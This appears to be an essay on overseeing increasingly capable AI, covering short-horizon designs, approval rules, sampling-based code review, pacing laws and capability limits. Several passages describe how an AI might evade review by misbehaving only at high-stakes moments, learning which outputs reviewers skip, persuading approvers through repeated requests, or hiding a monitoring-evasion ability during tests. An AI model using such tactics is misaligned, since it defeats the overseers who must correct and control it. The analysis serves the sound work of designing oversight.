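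Ganguly only sketches a proof, and the conclusion covers arbitrary environments. For a particular chaotic system whose error growth is known, the paper's formula puts an upper limit on the horizon, which leaves only a finite stretch of time to examine. Weather forecasters learn how far ahead they can predict by comparing old forecasts with what happened, without needing a proof. An overseer can do the same with an AI system's forecasts without relying on the system's assessment of itself. This works less well when conditions change or when the system has made few forecasts of that kind.

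Neither limit stops engineers from building systems that people can check, though checkable systems may be less capable. An overseer who can't verify an AI agent may still be able to verify a small program that controls what the agent can do. For example, a bank could prove that its software will never let an agent pay out more than £1,000 a day. The agent could still waste £1,000 every day, and the limit would hold only if the agent had no other way to move the money.

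## What low, high and uneven ceilings mean for oversight

Most plans for overseeing AI depend on where the ceilings on useful intelligence lie, although a verified payment limit protects a bank however clever its AI agent is. If the ceilings are low in the activities that decide who holds power, such as strategy and persuasion, people with good AI tools may keep pace with any system. If AI systems level off not far above human ability but are fast and cheap, people could understand each piece of their work and still be unable to read it all. If the ceilings are far above human ability, people must either rely on AI systems to oversee stronger ones or slow the development of the stronger ones.

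### Keeping strategy in human hands

Barak and Edelman expect low ceilings in strategy and would rely on short-horizon AI, whose work a person can judge piece by piece. They expect most of AI's power to come from such systems and argue that, by design, these systems cannot have a goal like taking over the world. If someone did build a system with long-term goals, engineers might still extract useful short-horizon parts from it.

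Barak and Edelman also think AI safety researchers have given up too early on prevention and deterrence. Societies prevent crimes with locks, deter them with punishments, and teach children values that make crime unattractive. Much research on losing control of AI has focused on the equivalent of teaching values, because researchers expect very powerful systems to get past locks and ignore threats. Barak and Edelman favour more work on prevention, including software with security proofs.

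Their plan works only if the human side has roughly as much short-horizon AI as its opponent. They accept that an AI with long-term goals could use short-horizon systems too, so one with ten times the computing power might win through better engineering even if its strategy were no better than a person's. People would also have to keep choosing the next task, because many short tasks add up to a long project and whoever chooses them sets its direction.

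One of Barak and Edelman's supporting observations is out of date. When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had achieved little outside games. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This does not refute Barak and Edelman's argument, because developers can also use reinforcement learning to train systems on short tasks.

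### Ordinary safeguards and the least careful users

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They observe that organisations already adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, often with good reason. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help in practice.

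Regulators can also add safeguards as problems appear. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A circuit breaker can stop an algorithm's trades even if nobody understands them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

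The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One is that control is enough without alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. The group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and it thinks this would produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

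The group also argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but 76% of doctors in a study the group cites had already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The group considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters.

The figure is weak evidence that people are losing control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. It is better evidence that an institution's safeguards will not constrain staff who adopt AI on their own. The point about AI companies is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from deployment, but a company could automate much of its own research with a system it has not yet released.

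### Restricting access and knowledge

Luuk, whose simulations suggested that waiting for authorisation delays a superintelligent agent proportionally more than an ordinary one, wants governments to concentrate on what AI systems can do and know. An agent can cause harm by discovering something new, by following a known recipe, or by using power that someone has already given it. Limiting its intelligence mainly affects discovery, because a system with authority over a power grid, for example, could cause a blackout without being clever.

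He recommends several restrictions:

- AI systems should only give advice by default, and a person should explicitly approve any action they take on their own.
- Critical actions should need several people's approval, preferably through separate channels or with physical keys.
- Developers should keep dangerous knowledge out of training data and out of the documents a system can search.
- Operators should add delays to critical digital actions, so that a system cannot complete them at machine speed.

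A persuasive system might talk people into giving it more access, so Luuk wants to divide authority among several people. Suppose an agent can persuade one approver in ten to accept a harmful request. If two people must agree independently, a request succeeds 1% of the time. But an agent that made 100 separate requests would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the rule also needs a limit on attempts and an investigation after each refusal.

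Luuk accepts that such restrictions would be futile, leaving only alignment, if every complex system had a flaw giving access to its most critical functions and a superintelligence could always find it. But he argues that finding a flaw is not enough, because the agent also needs the information and access to exploit it, and must act before anyone responds. This argument is good for a laboratory with locked doors but much weaker for automatic money transfers or cloud computing, where he concedes that an agent could do all of this very quickly.

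Competition will also push firms to remove the delays. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 50 days' worth of human thinking while it waits one day for approval, and a rival that skips the wait can use that time for work. Luuk objects to limits on intelligence partly because a less capable system is less useful, so another developer would build a stronger one. The same objection applies to his own restrictions, though a firm can limit them to the few actions that could do serious harm.

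### More work than anyone can review

Even if people can understand each piece of an AI system's work, there may be too much for them to check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They apply it to AI research, where AI systems increasingly write the code and run the experiments. They also distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since a company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools may still skip reviews to save time or money.

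Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for checking. AI agents also leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can subject them to continuous monitoring that its human staff would not accept. But automation can also widen the gap by producing more work to review, raising the stakes of each decision and giving companies a reason to employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot mistakes.

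Suppose a company's AI systems make 1,000 code changes a day and each takes half an hour to review. That is 500 hours of review a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. If the systems become ten times as productive, the company needs 625 reviewers, even though no single change has become harder to understand.

Most companies would check a sample instead. If reviewers check each output with a probability of 2% and recognise every bad one they see, they have a 2% chance of catching any particular bad output. If there are 100 bad outputs and reviewers select each one independently, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

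| Share of outputs checked | Chance of catching a single bad output | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Average number of the 100 that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 18% | 99.8 |
| 2% | 2% | 87% | 98 |
| 10% | 10% | More than 99.99% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | 50 |

Sampling can therefore reveal that a system often misbehaves, but it is not a reliable way to stop any particular act. If reviewers check 2% of outputs, an average of 49 bad ones get through before they catch the first. The company can stop the system and repair the damage if these are small bugs, but the discovery may come too late if one of them gives an intruder control of the company's computers.

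These figures also depend on the reviewers' skill. If they recognise only half of the bad outputs they read, the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 87% to 63%. A capable system trying to evade review might misbehave only once, when the stakes were highest, in which case the 2% figure would apply.

Overseers can do better by choosing what to check. Suppose reviewers have time to check 2% of all outputs, and 5% of outputs involve money, security settings or permissions. If they check only outputs in that category, they can cover 40% of it. If they can narrow the dangerous category to 2% of outputs, they can check all of it. The remaining risk comes from dangerous outputs that look harmless, and from a system that learns which outputs reviewers skip.

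AI reviewers can read the rest, but oversight then depends on how often those reviewers miss the same errors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies find out by rechecking accepted work and counting the faults the reviewers missed. They rate this among the most laborious of their 14 proposed measures. Easier ones include recording how researchers spend their time, listing what AI systems have permission to do, and tracking how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions.

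### Slowing the growth of the gap

If headroom is large, better sampling will not be enough, because human reviewers will stop understanding what they read. They could use a chain of trusted AI systems, each overseeing a stronger one, but in the Elo model this helps only when each overseer starts with an advantage. People also need time to find out whether each system is trustworthy before they let it judge the next.

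Pacing could provide that time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a set level of capability. In mid-November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what this would mean in practice. As a result, opponents could attack measures that supporters did not want, and supporters could promise benefits that no actual policy would bring.

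On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors without people. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

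Such a wait sets a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, so by Ord's argument capability could not become infinite in a finite time. It could still grow very quickly. A 90-day wait allows at most four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait allows at most six. If each cycle doubled capability, it could grow 16-fold in a year with the 90-day wait and 64-fold with the 60-day wait. The law would therefore also have to account for how much more capable each new model is than the last.

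According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait and will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve later ones. Two weeks adds little to a cycle when training a model takes months. The wait would matter more if AI shortened the rest of the cycle to days.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must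 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Pausing one company's largest training runs does little to delay these capabilities if its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time developers need to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks they can do so with the right choices, and he opposes a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it would require many years of slowdown. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland therefore wants an early pause to allow time for negotiations, and would resume development slowly if they failed.

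Their disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take, which nobody can estimate reliably. If two years is enough, American rules plus a modest agreement might work. If it takes ten, a 90-day wait between models would slow the growth of the gap, but it would still become very large.

### Limiting the gap itself

Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on the capability gap between superintelligence and people, as well as on the growth of that gap. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

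Altman and Brockman's reason is that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. The criticism is fair if companies can raise the limits whenever they feel confident, but the proposal could constrain them if an independent body had to approve each increase.

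An agreed limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which converts a model's loss into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. He would use the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

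Limiting perplexity has an advantage over capping computing power because it would account for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a fixed cap on computing power allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Pachocki has reason to want such a measure soon because, according to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

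Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his objections in detail.

- Loss after pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
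- A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The GPT-4.5 comparison is the most damaging, because an overseer needs a limit that stops the more capable system first. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what an overseer needs to know, but a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test.

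Even a perfect measure of loss would not show how a system's abilities compare with people's. People don't do science or run companies by predicting text, and a system can improve greatly on rare, difficult tasks while its average loss barely changes. To limit how far AI exceeds people, companies would have to compare the two on each task that matters for control, such as finding security flaws or deceiving a reviewer, because the gap could be small on one task and enormous on another.

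### Resilience without an agreed measure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose a different priority: societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect capabilities to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers, whether a person or an AI carried it out.

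Investing in resilience makes sense wherever the ceilings are, and it doesn't require any company to agree to slow down. Resilience also protects against human attackers and ordinary failures, so the money is not wasted if superintelligence never arrives. Its weakness is that some losses leave nobody able to recover. For example, backups can restore a hospital's records, but they would not help people who had permanently lost control of the institutions that run the hospital.

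### When one weak limit is enough

A ceiling far above human ability gives an overseer little protection, as in the Elo model, and even a low ceiling in one field may not be enough. An AI system could be no better than people at running a company and still be far better at breaking into its computers. How much this matters depends on whether a harmful plan needs success in every field or in just one. If a plan has five necessary steps, and a system is certain to succeed at four but has only a 5% chance at the fifth, the low ceiling at that step limits the whole plan to a 5% chance. But if the system has five separate plans, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%.

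Luuk emphasises the case in which every step must succeed. To cause a fast catastrophe, an agent must have the necessary knowledge or gain it quickly, use it to gain control, and then misuse that control. A weapon that requires new physical research would take too long to develop, because the experiments take months or years. But an attack that needs only existing knowledge and a network connection has no slow step, so limits on laboratory science would not prevent it.

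Large headroom does not make oversight hopeless either. Even a far more capable system cannot make a false certificate pass a sound check, and it may not be trying to deceive anyone. People can also refuse to give it certain powers. These protections are strongest for narrow, well-defined work, so a company relying on them would have to leave some valuable but uncheckable work to people or accept more risk.

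Slow physical bottlenecks are the most reassuring of the proposed limits, because they give overseers time to respond. Suppose a dangerous technology needs five years of experiments and a reliable defence against it needs four. A government that starts at once has the defence ready a year before the technology arrives, but one that waits two years for clear evidence has it a year too late. The bottleneck may also slow the defence, since vaccines need trials, factories take time to build, and legislatures rarely pass laws faster when an AI system drafts them.
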